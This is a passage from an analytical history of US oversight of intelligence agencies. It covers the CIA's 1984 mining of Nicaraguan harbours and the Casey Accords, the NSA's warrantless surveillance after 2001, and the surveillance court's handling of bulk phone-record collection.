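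Three days later the Senate approved the $21 million by 76 votes to 19, with Moynihan in favour, according to Taubman's *New York Times* analysis, *Latin Debate Refocused*. It is unclear how widely the staff's discovery was known by then. During the debate a member of the committee said that the president had approved the mining. Goldwater firmly denied it, and found out the next day that it was true. On 6 April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the CIA was behind the mining.

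### Had Casey told them?

Goldwater supported the Contra programme and had defended it on the Senate floor, so his anger was harder to dismiss as politics. On 9 April he wrote to Casey, "I am pissed off!" He called the mining an act of war and asked how Congress could back the president's foreign policy "when we don't know what the hell he is doing". The next day Casey briefed most of the Senate on the operation behind closed doors. Senators then voted 84 to 12 that no money should be spent on mining Nicaragua's ports. The resolution had no legal force, but White House officials said the mining had already stopped.

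The Senate had voted 76 to 19 for the programme five days earlier. A senator could want to fund the Contras and still oppose mining, but the two votes together are a fair indication of how much Casey's sentence had left out.

Casey at first conceded nothing, telling CIA employees in a bulletin on 12 April that the agency had complied with the letter and the spirit of the law. Robert McFarlane, the president's national security adviser, claimed that the proper committees had received "every important detail". Casey pointed out that he had mentioned the mining in two hearings and had briefed one senator separately. The CIA counted 11 congressional briefings that year at which the mining came up.

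Casey also had a legal argument. The 1980 law made each new covert action a "significant anticipated intelligence activity", but the Contra programme was not new. It had a finding, and Casey had briefed the Senate committee on it. The committee's report traced the dispute to uncertainty over whether a new step within an approved programme needed its own notice. Jake Garn, a Republican member, never accepted that Casey had failed to notify the committee.

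Goldwater answered that the law treated every CIA operation abroad as significant, except intelligence gathering. Moynihan made a more damaging objection when he announced on 15 April that he would resign as vice chairman. He argued that the briefing had not been "full", "current" or "prior", all of which the law required. Casey might dispute "full", but the mines were laid in January and not mentioned until March, so the briefing was not "prior". He also could not plead special secrecy, because the administration had not used the Gang of Eight exception.

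On the day Moynihan spoke, a CIA spokesman, George Lauder, told the *Times* that Casey had been ready to brief the senators in January and that the committee had asked for the delays. After Simmons gave his own account, Lauder checked and withdrew the claim, saying, "Rob Simmons is 100 percent correct." According to Snider, Moynihan believed the agency was running a disinformation campaign against Goldwater. Lauder called the episode a misunderstanding.

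On 26 April Casey apologised "profoundly" to the committee. The committee concluded in a public statement that it had not received adequate or timely information, and said that Casey agreed. He did not admit to breaking the law. Moynihan withdrew his resignation, but a month later Goldwater was still angry enough to send Casey a copy of the 1980 act with the duty to inform underlined by hand.

The description of the sentence comes from the committee's side, and the senators had an obvious motive to make it sound obscure. But Casey's apology makes it hard to believe that he had explained the CIA's part. Everything he said on 8 March may have been true, since there were mines in three harbours and the rebels had claimed them. He left out who had put them there, which was the one fact that would have made most senators object. His statement would still qualify under a law that counts disclosures.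 But oversight depends on whether listeners could have described the operation correctly afterwards, and on 8 March almost none of them could.

### Why nobody asked

The committee had learned in 1983 that the rebels were training to lay mines. When Casey listed mines among the rebels' achievements, members assumed that they were hearing the result of that training, and the September finding gave them no reason to suspect an American ship. They were also angry because it had emerged on 7 March that the administration had asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for the $21 million before asking them. This dispute dominated the next day's meeting, and Shultz apologised for the breach. While the senators focused on the funding request, Casey passed over the American role in the mining.

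These reasons help explain the senators' silence, but they are a weak excuse for it. Senators could reasonably discount an accusation from the Sandinistas, but not ignore it. Even if the Contras had carried out the whole operation themselves, a senator might have asked who supplied the mines and whose ships were likely to hit them. Casey was also addressing a committee with professional staff, unlike in the restricted briefings that Harman and Panetta would later criticise. One of the staff was a CIA veteran who recognised the agency's jargon as soon as he saw it. Pell, who was not on the committee, set off the discovery with one request.

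The committee came close to admitting this when it said that "some might have thought" it could have been more vigilant. Moynihan had once said of the agencies that "we cannot know what we are not told". The senators had not been told about the ship, but they did know about the mines.

### Evasion by omission

| Question | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did officials tell? | The committee | The committee, and one member separately by Casey's account |
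| When? | 31 January, some weeks after the mining began | 8 and 13 March; staff learned the full story on 2 April |
| How accurately? | Probably in some detail | One sentence, without the CIA's role |
| What could they do? | Object to the president, oppose further money | The same once they knew; before that, ask questions |
| What did they do? | Nothing that Snider records before April | Backed $21 million, then condemned the mining |

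The CIA evaded the Senate committee through delay and omission. The president's approval means that the agency was not acting alone. The evasion succeeded partly because the senators did not press, a lesser fault than acquiescence because they did not know enough to object. They also differed from Saltonstall in that their staff had been trying since January to get Casey to appear before them.

It is odd that the CIA told the House committee, which opposed the programme, about the mining but did not tell the friendlier Senate committee. If Casey had planned to conceal the mining from Congress, he would have had more reason to hide it from the House. Lauder said the agency had delayed the Senate briefing because it thought some senators wanted Shultz to testify and had tried to fit his schedule. Simmons replied that Casey knew by 27 February that the committee wanted its briefing with or without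 Shultz. The delay suited the administration, which needed the Senate's votes for more money, but this does not prove that the votes were the motive.

It is less clear whether the House committee acquiesced. It learned of the mining late, but about two months before the public learned of the CIA's role, and Snider mentions no protest from it in that time. Its silence is unlikely to have meant consent, since the House had already voted to end the whole programme. The committee does not seem to have alerted its Senate counterpart either. Under the single joint committee that Mansfield had wanted in 1956, members of both chambers would at least have heard the same briefing.

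### The Casey Accords

On 6 June 1984, with Reagan's approval, Casey signed a written agreement with Goldwater and Moynihan, later known as the Casey Accords. It settled the legal question in the committee's favour by requiring advance notice of any new step within an existing covert programme that was significant in its own right. The agreement listed signs of significance, including political sensitivity, the risk of serious consequences, the involvement of American personnel, and approval by the president or by someone more senior than routine operations required, and the mining had nearly all of them.

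The Accords also specified the papers the committee would receive with each finding and provided for a yearly review of every covert programme. The senators would tell Casey which kinds of activity they wanted to hear about. These terms sensibly clarified a vague law, but before the end of the year Goldwater and Moynihan had to ask for fixed deadlines, because delays within the executive branch could still hold up notice until after an operation had started.

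The mining also lost the administration its funding for the Contras. The House would not accept the $21 million, and the Senate gave way in July. In October Congress stopped paying for the Contras' war until at least the end of February 1985, and required a vote of both chambers to resume. The Senate committee blamed this partly on poor management of the programme. Congress had an effective remedy in this case, but only because the mining had become public and the House already wanted to end the funding.

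The Accords required a joint review of their effectiveness within a year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1985) did not have a version ready to send to Casey until 25 October 1985, and Durenberger, who had succeeded Goldwater as chairman, was still writing to Casey about the review on 7 November (*Letter to William J. Casey from Dave Durenberger*, 1985). Four weeks later Reagan signed the first of two findings on secret arms sales to Iran. His staff used profits from the sales to supply the Contras. According to Snider's chapter *Oversight of Covert Action*, both findings directed that the intelligence committees not be told.

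The agreement had lasted 18 months. It specified which operations a CIA director had to report, which addressed both honest doubt about what to report and partial disclosures like Casey's in March 1984. It did not protect the committees against a president who ordered the director to stay silent, and the law did not require the president himself to inform them until 1991.

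## Warrantless surveillance after 11 September, 2001–2008

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept communications inside the United States without going to the surveillance court. The NSA briefed members of Congress or their staff on the programme 17 times before the press exposed it in December 2005. Bush's officials therefore had a stronger claim to have informed Congress than William Casey, who argued in 1984 that one sentence about mines was enough. Unlike Reagan, Bush had a personal legal duty to keep the intelligence committees informed.

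Most of what the public knows about the surveillance comes from a review that Congress ordered in 2008. The short version is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Inspectors General of the Justice Department (DoJ), the Defense Department (DoD), the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). They also wrote a longer classified version (2009), which the government later released with many passages blacked out. They interviewed about 200 people, but several central figures declined or did not reply, including John Ashcroft, the attorney general at the time, and David Addington, the vice president's counsel.

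### What the programme collected

Under the President's Surveillance Program, the NSA intercepted the content of international telephone calls and internet messages when it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. It also collected telephone and internet metadata in bulk. Analysts searched the records for the contacts of a suspect's number, then for the contacts of those contacts. In 2006 the NSA estimated that its analysts would see about one in every four million of the telephone records it held, which suggests that most of the records concerned people whom nobody suspected.

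Addington drafted the first authorisation, and its wording also allowed the NSA to intercept calls that began and ended inside the United States. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, told the inspectors general that he noticed this only when Addington raised it. He said he replied that the NSA would not collect such calls.

The 1978 surveillance law banned electronic surveillance inside the country unless a statute allowed it. To listen to a call on an American wire, the NSA ordinarily needed a judge to approve the target first. In an emergency the attorney general could let surveillance start up to 72 hours before the court's order, but only after making sure that the request would satisfy the court. Hayden thought this process was too slow. Bush's authorisation removed the judge and let NSA staff decide whose communications to intercept. Bush relied on his powers as commander in chief and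 on Congress's resolution authorising force against those behind the attacks. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, concluded in secret opinions that the 1978 law could not restrict the president.

Bush signed 43 authorisations, each lasting 30 to 60 days. The short terms were less of a safeguard than they seemed, because the memos written to justify each renewal described the current terrorist threat and did not routinely assess whether the programme was helping. The CIA, and later a counterterrorism centre, wrote these memos, and the officials who prepared them came to call them the "scary memos". When a draft did not make a compelling case for renewal, a CIA lawyer sometimes sent it back and asked for more threat information. In 2006 the FBI studied a sample of the programme's leads and found that 1.2 per cent had helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspect or recruit an informant.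 Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, reasonably answered that he would not dismiss a programme because of its percentage of hits. But the overseers would have needed such figures to judge the programme, and for more than four years nobody had compiled them.

Congress might well have changed the law if the president had asked. In the days after the attacks, the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president conduct foreign intelligence surveillance without a court order. On 20 September the NSA's general counsel wrote to the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, to ask whether the idea had merit. The inspectors general found no reply and could not determine why the proposal went no further. Because a sympathetic committee was already working on the problem, it is hard to argue that only secrecy could have given the NSA the speed it needed.

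### Whom the White House told

Hayden could clear operational staff himself, but he needed the White House's permission to clear members of Congress, judges, or even his own agency's inspector general. The inspector general was not cleared until August 2002, ten months after the programme began. According to the NSA's general counsel at the time, the president would not allow it earlier. Hayden thought it would have been inappropriate to clear the inspector general before the operations had settled down, though he also recalled having to "make a case" to the White House when the time came.

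On 2 October 2001 Hayden told the House intelligence committee, and members of the Senate committee by telephone, that he was expanding the NSA's work under its existing powers. Two days later Bush approved a much larger expansion, which included surveillance without warrants. On 25 October Hayden and White House officials briefed only four members of the committees on it: Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, the chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee, and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate committee.

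From then until January 2007, Hayden and his successor gave about 49 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, 32 of them after the press exposure. Hayden told the inspectors general that no one at any of the briefings suggested that the NSA should stop, and that he had stayed as long as people had questions.

The 17 earlier briefings averaged about one every three months, but no member received nearly that many. Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat from West Virginia, became vice chairman of the Senate committee in January 2003. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service on the Senate Select Committee* (2014), by his former staff members Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, lists three briefings in his first two years and two more in 2005. The staff had an interest in his reputation, but the dates are specific, and a smaller number of briefings does not obviously flatter him.

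In 2002 the House and Senate intelligence committees held a joint inquiry into the attacks, led by Graham and Goss. Hayden testified in public on 17 October and urged the members to ask their constituents where the line between security and liberty should fall. According to Adler and colleagues, 13 of the 15 senators and 18 of the 20 House members on the committees did not then know that the NSA had been operating without warrants for a year. The inquiry's report criticised the NSA for its caution, before the attacks, about collecting intelligence related to activities in the United States. Graham and Goss knew that the NSA had since abandoned that caution. Whatever they felt about the secrecy rules, they let their colleagues investigate the agency without that information.

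### Rockefeller's letter

Rockefeller's second briefing was on 17 July 2003. Afterwards he consulted the committee's Democratic staff director, without revealing what he had heard, and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand. Officials had told Rockefeller that he must write the letter himself, according to a book by the journalist James Risen that Adler and colleagues cite. In the letter, he pointed out that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was. "I feel unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities," he wrote. The briefing had reminded him of a Pentagon data-collection project run by John Poindexter, which added to his concern about the administration's direction on surveillance.

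Cheney did not answer. The staff's account mentions no further protest from Rockefeller until the programme became public. In late 2005, when the *New York Times* was preparing its story, Hayden asked Rockefeller to tell the paper's editors that he supported the programme and feared that exposing it would do harm, but Rockefeller did not. Four days after the story appeared, he released the letter, having checked with Hayden that it contained nothing classified.

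Bush said that the members his officials briefed had been able to express approval or disapproval. Rockefeller denied this, as did Pelosi, who had also written a letter about the NSA's activities. Other members who attended said they could not recall any objection. Hayden's claim that nobody asked him to stop may be literally true, since Rockefeller did not ask for that in his letter. But Rockefeller did not support the programme either. He declined to endorse it and explained that he lacked the means to judge it.

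Rockefeller's protest was still cautious, because he did not demand that the whole committee hear about the programme, the remedy the law most clearly supported. In January 2006 Cumming, the Congressional Research Service analyst, thought from the public descriptions that the NSA was collecting intelligence and that the programme was probably not a covert action. If so, limiting notice to the Gang of Eight "would appear to be inconsistent with the law", because only covert actions qualify for that exception. Jane Harman, who had succeeded Pelosi as the House committee's senior Democrat, made the same point about covert action in a letter to Bush that month. The administration had usually briefed only the still smaller Gang of Four.

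Cumming also wrote that the administration might cite its duty to protect sources and methods, and argue that merely discussing the programme would put them at risk. It could add that committee leaders had for years accepted restricted briefings on intelligence collection. The first argument might excuse withholding sensitive details, but not hiding the programme's existence. The second is harder to answer, because the leaders' deference had given the White House a precedent for not briefing the other members.

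### The judges and the tainted evidence

The NSA passed leads to the FBI, and some of this information ended up in applications to the surveillance court for ordinary warrants. A judge could therefore approve a wiretap partly on the basis of information that the NSA had gathered without court approval. James Baker ran the Justice Department office that presents these applications. Nobody told him about the programme until he came upon "strange, unattributed" language that pointed to its existence.

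On 31 January 2002 Ashcroft, Hayden and Yoo briefed the court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth. Ashcroft told him that the president had acted lawfully, and stressed that nobody was asking the court to approve the programme. Baker then proposed handling the applications through a procedure that became known as "scrubbing". His office listed all the NSA information in each application and every number or address it proposed to monitor. The NSA checked the list and marked anything that came from the programme or was already under its surveillance. Lamberth required the government to bring all the affected applications to him alone, and his colleagues on the court knew nothing about it.

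Colleen Kollar-Kotelly succeeded him in May 2002 and was stricter. She asked about the president's authority and was allowed to read a letter from Yoo at the White House, but not to keep it. She recalled that it gave a broad overview of the legal case and did not analyse the programme's specifics. She ordered the Justice Department to remove from applications anything the programme had produced. If the removal weakened the case for probable cause, Baker had to tell her, and she would assess the application knowing that the government had left out relevant information. It seems unlikely that a judge could keep that knowledge from affecting her decision.

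Lamberth had let the department use a phrase in applications to signal that the programme was already monitoring a target. Kollar-Kotelly ended this because she did not want to appear to sanction the programme. In 2004 she tightened the rules again. If a telephone number or address in an application had also appeared in one of the programme's reports, the FBI had to show that it had found the number or address independently or inevitably would have.

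These rules were a burden. Baker had to ask his own lawyers to change applications without explaining why, and he told them that they need not sign anything that made them uncomfortable. Kollar-Kotelly asked unsuccessfully for more judges to be told of the programme. By November 2004 she was handling so many of the court's applications that she let other judges take the scrubbed ones. The rest of the court learned of the programme only in January 2006, after newspapers had reported it. But the inspectors general found no instance in which the rules prevented the government from getting a warrant.

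Lamberth and Kollar-Kotelly took some care to keep the programme's results out of warrants, and the court's reputation for honest dealing depended on it. They did not confront the programme itself, though it is unclear what they could have done, since the court rules on applications and nobody had applied for approval. But the inspectors general concluded that the court and Baker's office had effectively become part of the programme's operations. By separating the programme's results from other intelligence, the judges helped warrantless and court-approved surveillance run side by side.

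### The Justice Department refuses

The first effective opposition to the programme came from inside the Justice Department. After Yoo left in May 2003, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith took over his work on it. They reread his opinions and found, among other faults, that they did not adequately describe what the NSA was doing. In December 2003 they took their doubts to Gonzales and Addington, who said they would "agree to pull the plug" if the problems proved serious enough. Goldsmith also wanted to bring in the deputy attorney general, James Comey. According to Goldsmith's notes, Gonzales and Addington bristled at the idea, but the White House agreed in late January 2004.

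The authorisation then in force expired on 11 March. On 4 March Comey discussed the legal problems over lunch with Ashcroft, who agreed with him. Three hours later Ashcroft fell ill with severe pancreatitis and went into hospital, and Comey took over his powers. Goldsmith sent the White House a copy of the memo explaining why Comey could do so.

On 6 March Goldsmith and Philbin told Gonzales and Addington that some activities had to stop, and the next day the White House officials disagreed. On 9 March Gonzales asked Goldsmith to support a 30-day extension, after which Ashcroft might be well enough to sign, but Goldsmith refused. At noon that day Cheney, Hayden, Mueller and others met at the White House without the three Justice Department lawyers. Cheney suggested that the president "may have to reauthorize without [the] blessing of DoJ", according to Mueller's notes, and Mueller replied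 that he could have a problem with that. Cheney later told Comey that refusing would put thousands of lives at risk, but Comey still refused to support certain activities unless the president modified them.

### 10 March 2004

On the morning of Wednesday 10 March, Bush instructed Cheney to call in the leaders of Congress and tell them about the impasse. Early that afternoon Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin confirmed to one another that they would not change their position.

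Between four and five o'clock, Cheney, Gonzales, Hayden and the heads of the CIA met the Gang of Eight in the White House Situation Room. The eight were Goss and Harman from the House committee, Rockefeller and his chairman, Pat Roberts, from the Senate committee, and the party leaders, Dennis Hastert, Pelosi, Bill Frist and Tom Daschle. This was the full group's first briefing on the programme. No one from the Justice Department was there, because the White House had not invited anyone. Gonzales said that after this meeting Bush sent him and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, to see Ashcroft in intensive care.

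At 6:20 Card phoned the hospital to say the president would be calling. Ashcroft's wife told his FBI guard that he would not take the call. At 6:45 Card and Bush called together and, according to the guard's notes, "insisted on speaking" to Ashcroft. Mrs Ashcroft took the call and learned that Card and Gonzales were on their way.

The news had reached Comey by about seven, while his driver was taking him home. He told the driver to head for the hospital, called his chief of staff to summon as many of his people as possible, and asked Mueller to come and witness Ashcroft's condition. Comey arrived between 7:10 and 7:30, ran up the stairs and found Ashcroft in a darkened room, hardly able to focus. Goldsmith and Philbin followed within minutes. According to Goldsmith's notes, they advised Ashcroft not to sign anything.

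Gonzales and Card came in at 7:35. Gonzales carried the new authorisation in an envelope and said that it needed renewing. Comey later testified that Ashcroft described his legal objections in strong terms, then said that they did not matter because Comey was the acting attorney general, and pointed to him. Gonzales and Card left at 7:40 without acknowledging Comey. Mueller saw Ashcroft at about 8:00 and described him as "feeble, barely articulate, clearly stressed". At 11:00 Comey went to the White House with the solicitor general as his witness, and the two sides agreed only that there was a "situation".

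The next morning Bush signed the authorisation anyway, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general. The authorisation asserted that the president's powers as commander in chief displaced any contrary law, including the 1978 act. At noon Mueller told Card that keeping the department out of the congressional briefing and then going to Ashcroft gave a strong impression that the White House was trying "to do an end run" around Comey. Card replied that he and Gonzales had not known at the time that Comey was acting attorney general, though Goldsmith's memo saying so was marked as copied to Gonzales.

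At about 1:30 in the morning on 12 March, Mueller drafted a letter by hand, saying that he would withdraw the FBI from the programme and that he would resign if the president ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. Comey and Goldsmith also drafted resignation letters, and Comey believed that several other senior officials and a large part of his staff would have resigned with him. After the daily threat briefing that morning, Bush took Comey aside. Comey thought Bush had not known the full extent of the department's concerns, and told him that the White House staff had known for weeks. Bush then told Mueller to work with Comey on the legal problems so that the FBI could keep taking part.

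On 16 March Comey wrote that the unsupported activities should stop immediately. Gonzales answered that evening that the president had settled the legal question for the whole executive branch. The next day, however, Bush decided to change the programme, and he signed amendments on 19 March and 2 April.

His changes are blacked out in the released texts. Drawing on a draft NSA report leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, Adler and colleagues say that the main dispute was over the bulk collection of internet metadata, and that this collection was suspended on 19 March. It resumed in July under an order from the surveillance court. The interception of calls and messages continued without warrants for almost three more years.

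Officials inside the executive branch had therefore forced a change that none of the outside overseers had demanded. It helped that they could read the legal opinions and question the NSA about the facts, and that any president would have struggled to explain a wave of resignations at the Justice Department and the FBI in an election year. Even so, they objected only to parts of the programme, and Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating. The outcome also depended on a few individuals, since the department had raised no such objection in the two years before Goldsmith and Philbin arrived.

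### What the Gang of Eight agreed to

Gonzales told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2007 that the "consensus in the room" had been to continue the activities, "at least for now". His account largely matches his handwritten notes of the meeting, which also record that individual leaders voiced concerns. Pelosi, Rockefeller and Daschle then issued statements denying there had been a consensus. The inspectors general did not interview the leaders about the meeting because they considered this outside the scope of their review.

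emptywheel's *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings*, an early 2008 blog post by a critic of the programme, quotes a press report that partly reconciles the two accounts. In that report, Pelosi's spokesman did not dispute that most of those present favoured continuing, but said that she had dissented and supported Comey's objections. If the spokesman was counting only the eight legislators, four of whom were Republicans, at least one Democrat agreed to continue. Pelosi's account fits poorly with Hayden's claim that no one had ever suggested stopping, unless he meant stopping the programme altogether.

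The congressional leaders knew that the Justice Department objected, so this is the clearest point at which overseers had enough information to act. But they heard about the objections from the officials who wanted to override them. Nobody appears to have asked for Comey, although he was working a short drive away. Ashcroft wrote in May that he had been certifying the programme on the basis of a "misimpression" of some activities until Philbin and Goldsmith explained it to him. If the attorney general had misunderstood it for more than two years, legislators without staff or documents may well have misunderstood it too.

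According to the leaked draft, as Adler and colleagues report it, one of Hayden's reasons for carrying on the next day without the attorney general's signature was that the members he had briefed "were supportive of continuing the Program". Whatever the eight leaders intended, the White House could use their support in place of the Justice Department's approval, although they had no legal power to grant that approval.

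### Evasion of the many, acquiescence of the few

| Question | Committee leaders, 2001–2005 | Gang of Eight, 10 March 2004 | Presiding judges, 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did officials tell? | Usually the chair and senior minority member of each committee | All eight | One judge at a time |
| When? | From three weeks after the start | The day before the authorisation expired | Almost four months after the start |
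| How accurately? | Uncertain, and they had no means of checking | They learned of the legal dispute, but only from the White House's side | In outline, with little legal analysis |
| What could they do? | Protest, demand notice to the full committees, oppose funds | Ask to hear Comey, withhold support, offer legislation | Restrict the use of the results in warrants |
| What did they do? | Rockefeller and Pelosi wrote letters | Most seem to have favoured continuing, and Pelosi says she dissented | Kept the results out of applications |

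This was plain evasion of the other members of the two committees. The White House was responsible for it, since Hayden, who gave the briefings, could not choose who attended.

The committee leaders' conduct was closer to acquiescence. They knew from October 2001 that the NSA was intercepting communications without warrants, and the programme continued. Their position was weak, much like the chairwoman's in the harder version of the ferry example. But they accepted restrictions that the law did not clearly impose. Demanding that the full committees be informed would at least have forced the White House to defend its reading of the statute. Rockefeller and Pelosi deserve more credit than the leaders who put nothing on record.

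One piece of evidence for capture is Goss's career. He heard about the programme in 2001 as chairman of the House committee and attended the March 2004 meeting. Later in 2004 he became director of central intelligence and signed the threat memos recommending that the president renew the programme. But he may simply have thought the programme sound in both posts, and one man's career cannot show that a committee shared the outlook of the agencies it oversaw.

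### Immunity for the telephone companies, 2008

After the exposure in December 2005 the committees pressed harder, with modest results. Rockefeller asked Roberts in January 2006 for a full investigation. In March the administration agreed to inform a subcommittee of seven senators, and in May the whole committee gained some access. But in September Rockefeller told the Senate that he had been asking since February for the presidential orders and legal opinions, and had received only a fax of talking points. Two-thirds of the NSA's briefings date from this period, but Congress did not get the documents it needed to check what it heard.

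In January 2007 a surveillance court judge approved orders that allowed the government to continue the interceptions under the 1978 law, and Bush let the programme lapse. In April another judge, Roger Vinson, refused to renew the main order on the same terms. He held that a judge, not the NSA, had to find probable cause for each target, and that any change to that requirement was up to Congress. Congress passed a temporary law in August and the FISA Amendments Act in July 2008, which gave the government broader power over international communications than the part of the programme that Bush had acknowledged.

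The 2008 act also granted immunity to the telephone companies that had helped the NSA. Customers had sued them for enormous damages. The companies had an understandable defence, because the government had assured them that the attorney general had approved the programme. Gonzales told the inspectors general that reassuring the companies was one reason for having the attorney general certify it. emptywheel argued that this defence failed after 11 March 2004, when the companies kept cooperating on the basis of a certificate from the White House counsel, who had no authority under the statute that protects companies in such cases. If that is right, the companies most needed immunity for the weeks when the Justice Department had refused its approval.

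Rockefeller, who by then chaired the Senate committee, supported immunity for the companies, according to emptywheel. Pelosi, now Speaker, held it up in the House early in 2008, and Harman opposed granting it without full disclosure. Congress as a whole approved it in a public vote a few months later, so nobody could blame the rules of a restricted briefing. Immunity also ended the lawsuits, in which an ordinary court could have ruled on what the president had done.

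Congress also used the act to tighten the rule that surveillance must follow the statutes. Rockefeller backed this change, which responded to the administration's claim that the 2001 resolution on force gave it authority. Congress ordered the inspectors general to investigate the programme as well. They delivered their findings on 10 July 2009, exactly a year after Bush signed the act, so members had voted to protect the companies before they could read a full official account.

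## Bulk phone and internet records, 2004–2015

While Congress and the press argued from 2006 to 2008 about the NSA's interception of calls and messages, the agency was also collecting metadata in bulk. It had begun in 2001, under the same presidential orders as the interception, and continued long after Bush let his programme lapse. The surveillance court's presiding judges had earlier tried to keep the programme's results out of their warrants, but the court authorised the bulk collection of internet records in July 2004 and of telephone records in May 2006.

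The fullest public account of the telephone programme is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Congress created the board, an independent agency within the executive branch, to weigh counterterrorism measures against civil liberties. The board might have examined the programme much earlier, but it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012.

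### How nearly every call became "relevant"

The 1978 surveillance law, as Congress later amended it, lets a judge approve a "pen register", a device that records the numbers a telephone dials but not what anyone says. Newer versions can capture the address lines of an email. The government must show that the information is relevant to an investigation. After Bush suspended the collection of internet metadata in March 2004, his administration asked the court for approval to resume it under this provision.

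Kollar-Kotelly, still the presiding judge, agreed in a long opinion. She accepted that only a very small percentage of the records would bear directly on terrorism, but reasoned that the whole collection was relevant because analysts could not find those records without gathering the rest. She deferred on whether the method would work to the senior officials who had explained it to her. She limited the collection to communications channels relatively likely to carry terrorists' messages. Analysts could search the records only for an account or address that they suspected was linked to a target, and they had to be able to justify the suspicion with specific facts, a standard called "reasonable articulable suspicion".

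The government kept collecting telephone records under presidential orders for almost two more years. After the *New York Times* exposed the interceptions in December 2005, the telephone companies grew uneasy about handing over records without a court order, and by early 2006 reporters at *USA Today* were investigating the collection. The government turned to Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 counterterrorism law. The section allowed the FBI to ask the court for an order to produce "any tangible things" for a terrorism investigation.

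Congress was then deciding whether to renew Section 215, which critics wanted to narrow. In March 2006 it renewed the section and required the government to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an authorised investigation. Previously the FBI had only to state that it wanted the records for such an investigation. During the debate, government lawyers were planning to use the section to collect the calling records of most of the country. The collection was secret, so nobody mentioned it in the public debate.

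The government's legal memorandum is dated 23 May 2006. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application the next day, though the court's staff may well have seen a draft earlier. His ten-page order made the findings the statute required but did not explain them. The memorandum relied heavily on Kollar-Kotelly's reasoning. The lawyers argued that all the records were relevant because the NSA's method needed all of them. They did not discuss the fact that she had confined the internet collection to promising channels. The telephone companies would hand over nearly all their call records, including those of local calls.

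The lawyers also left out legal points that weakened their case. Section 215 provided for the FBI, not the NSA, to receive records. It did not mention making a company hand over records it had not yet created, which a daily feed of new calls requires. Another statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, forbade telephone companies to give customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, and an order under Section 215 was not on the list. The government raised this conflict with the court only in late 2008. The court answered that the FBI could already obtain calling records with a letter that no judge reviews, so Congress could not have meant to forbid the same thing with a judge's approval. The board thought that judges should not rewrite a clear statute because they found it odd.

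Its main objection was to the government's reading of "relevant". Under that reading, any body of records becomes relevant as soon as an agency has a tool that works by searching all of it, so the word no longer limits what can be collected. The statute also required the records to be relevant to "an" investigation. In its applications, the government instead listed many terrorist organisations, said that the FBI was investigating all of them, and claimed that every record was relevant to every investigation.

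Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, did not accept this legal conclusion, and a federal judge in New York had already upheld the government's reading, so competent lawyers could evidently disagree. But the surveillance court adopted that reading after hearing only the government's side, and none of its judges wrote an opinion explaining it for the telephone programme until August 2013, after the public had learned of the collection. Kaufman (2014), a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), noted that defenders often cited the court's continued involvement as proof that the programme was lawful. Judges renewed the order about every 90 days, but renewals without written reasons are weak evidence that each judge reconsidered the question.

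The orders did limit how the NSA could use the records. Its analysts could search only for a telephone number that met the standard of reasonable suspicion, one of seven officials had to approve the search, and the agency had to destroy each record after five years. From an approved number, analysts could follow three "hops", to its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had been in contact with 50 others and none overlapped, a single search would reach more than 127,000 numbers, so the suspicion requirement protected people far less than it seemed to, even when the NSA obeyed it.

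### Judge Walton and the alert list

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned at an NSA briefing on the telephone programme that the agency had been breaking the rule on searches every day, and they promptly told the court. Reggie Walton, the judge who had most recently renewed the programme, demanded an explanation and asked whether he should take action against anyone responsible. His order of 2 March (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009), which stayed secret for more than four years, describes what the government told him.

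The NSA kept an "alert list" of telephone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. As each day's call records arrived from the companies, a computer system compared them with the list and notified analysts of any match. This comparison searched the records, and the court allowed searches only for numbers that met its standard. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11 per cent) met that standard. The NSA had built the system when the collection still ran on presidential orders, and kept using it under the court's orders.

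The court had asked about the NSA's compliance from the start. In August 2006, in its first report to the judges, the agency described an alert list of 3,980 phone numbers and falsely assured them that every foreign number on it had met the standard. The NSA lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to make sure it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. Judge Howard then asked an NSA witness at a hearing to affirm that the report was accurate. The agency repeated much the same description in every later report until December 2008, and the judges relied on it when they renewed the programme.

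The NSA said some of its staff thought the rule covered only "archived" data, so they could search new records freely before archiving them. Walton replied that this reading "strains credulity", because it would have let the agency decide when the rule applied. The NSA's lawyers had also approved the alert list partly because it resembled procedures the agency used in its other collection work. Walton suspected the real cause was that the NSA had treated records it held under a court's conditions like any other intelligence.

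Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, gave the court a further explanation that is in some ways more worrying. He said the people who reviewed the first report had used the same terms to mean different things, and that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

Walton found other violations:

- In April 2008, over five days, 31 analysts searched the records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard.
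- The NSA retrained them and changed its software, but in December one analyst who had not installed the change made the same mistake with five numbers.
- In December and January two analysts searched for 280 more unchecked numbers, apparently with the new software in place.
- On 18 February 2009 the NSA discovered that a second automated tool had been searching the records without approved numbers since May 2006.

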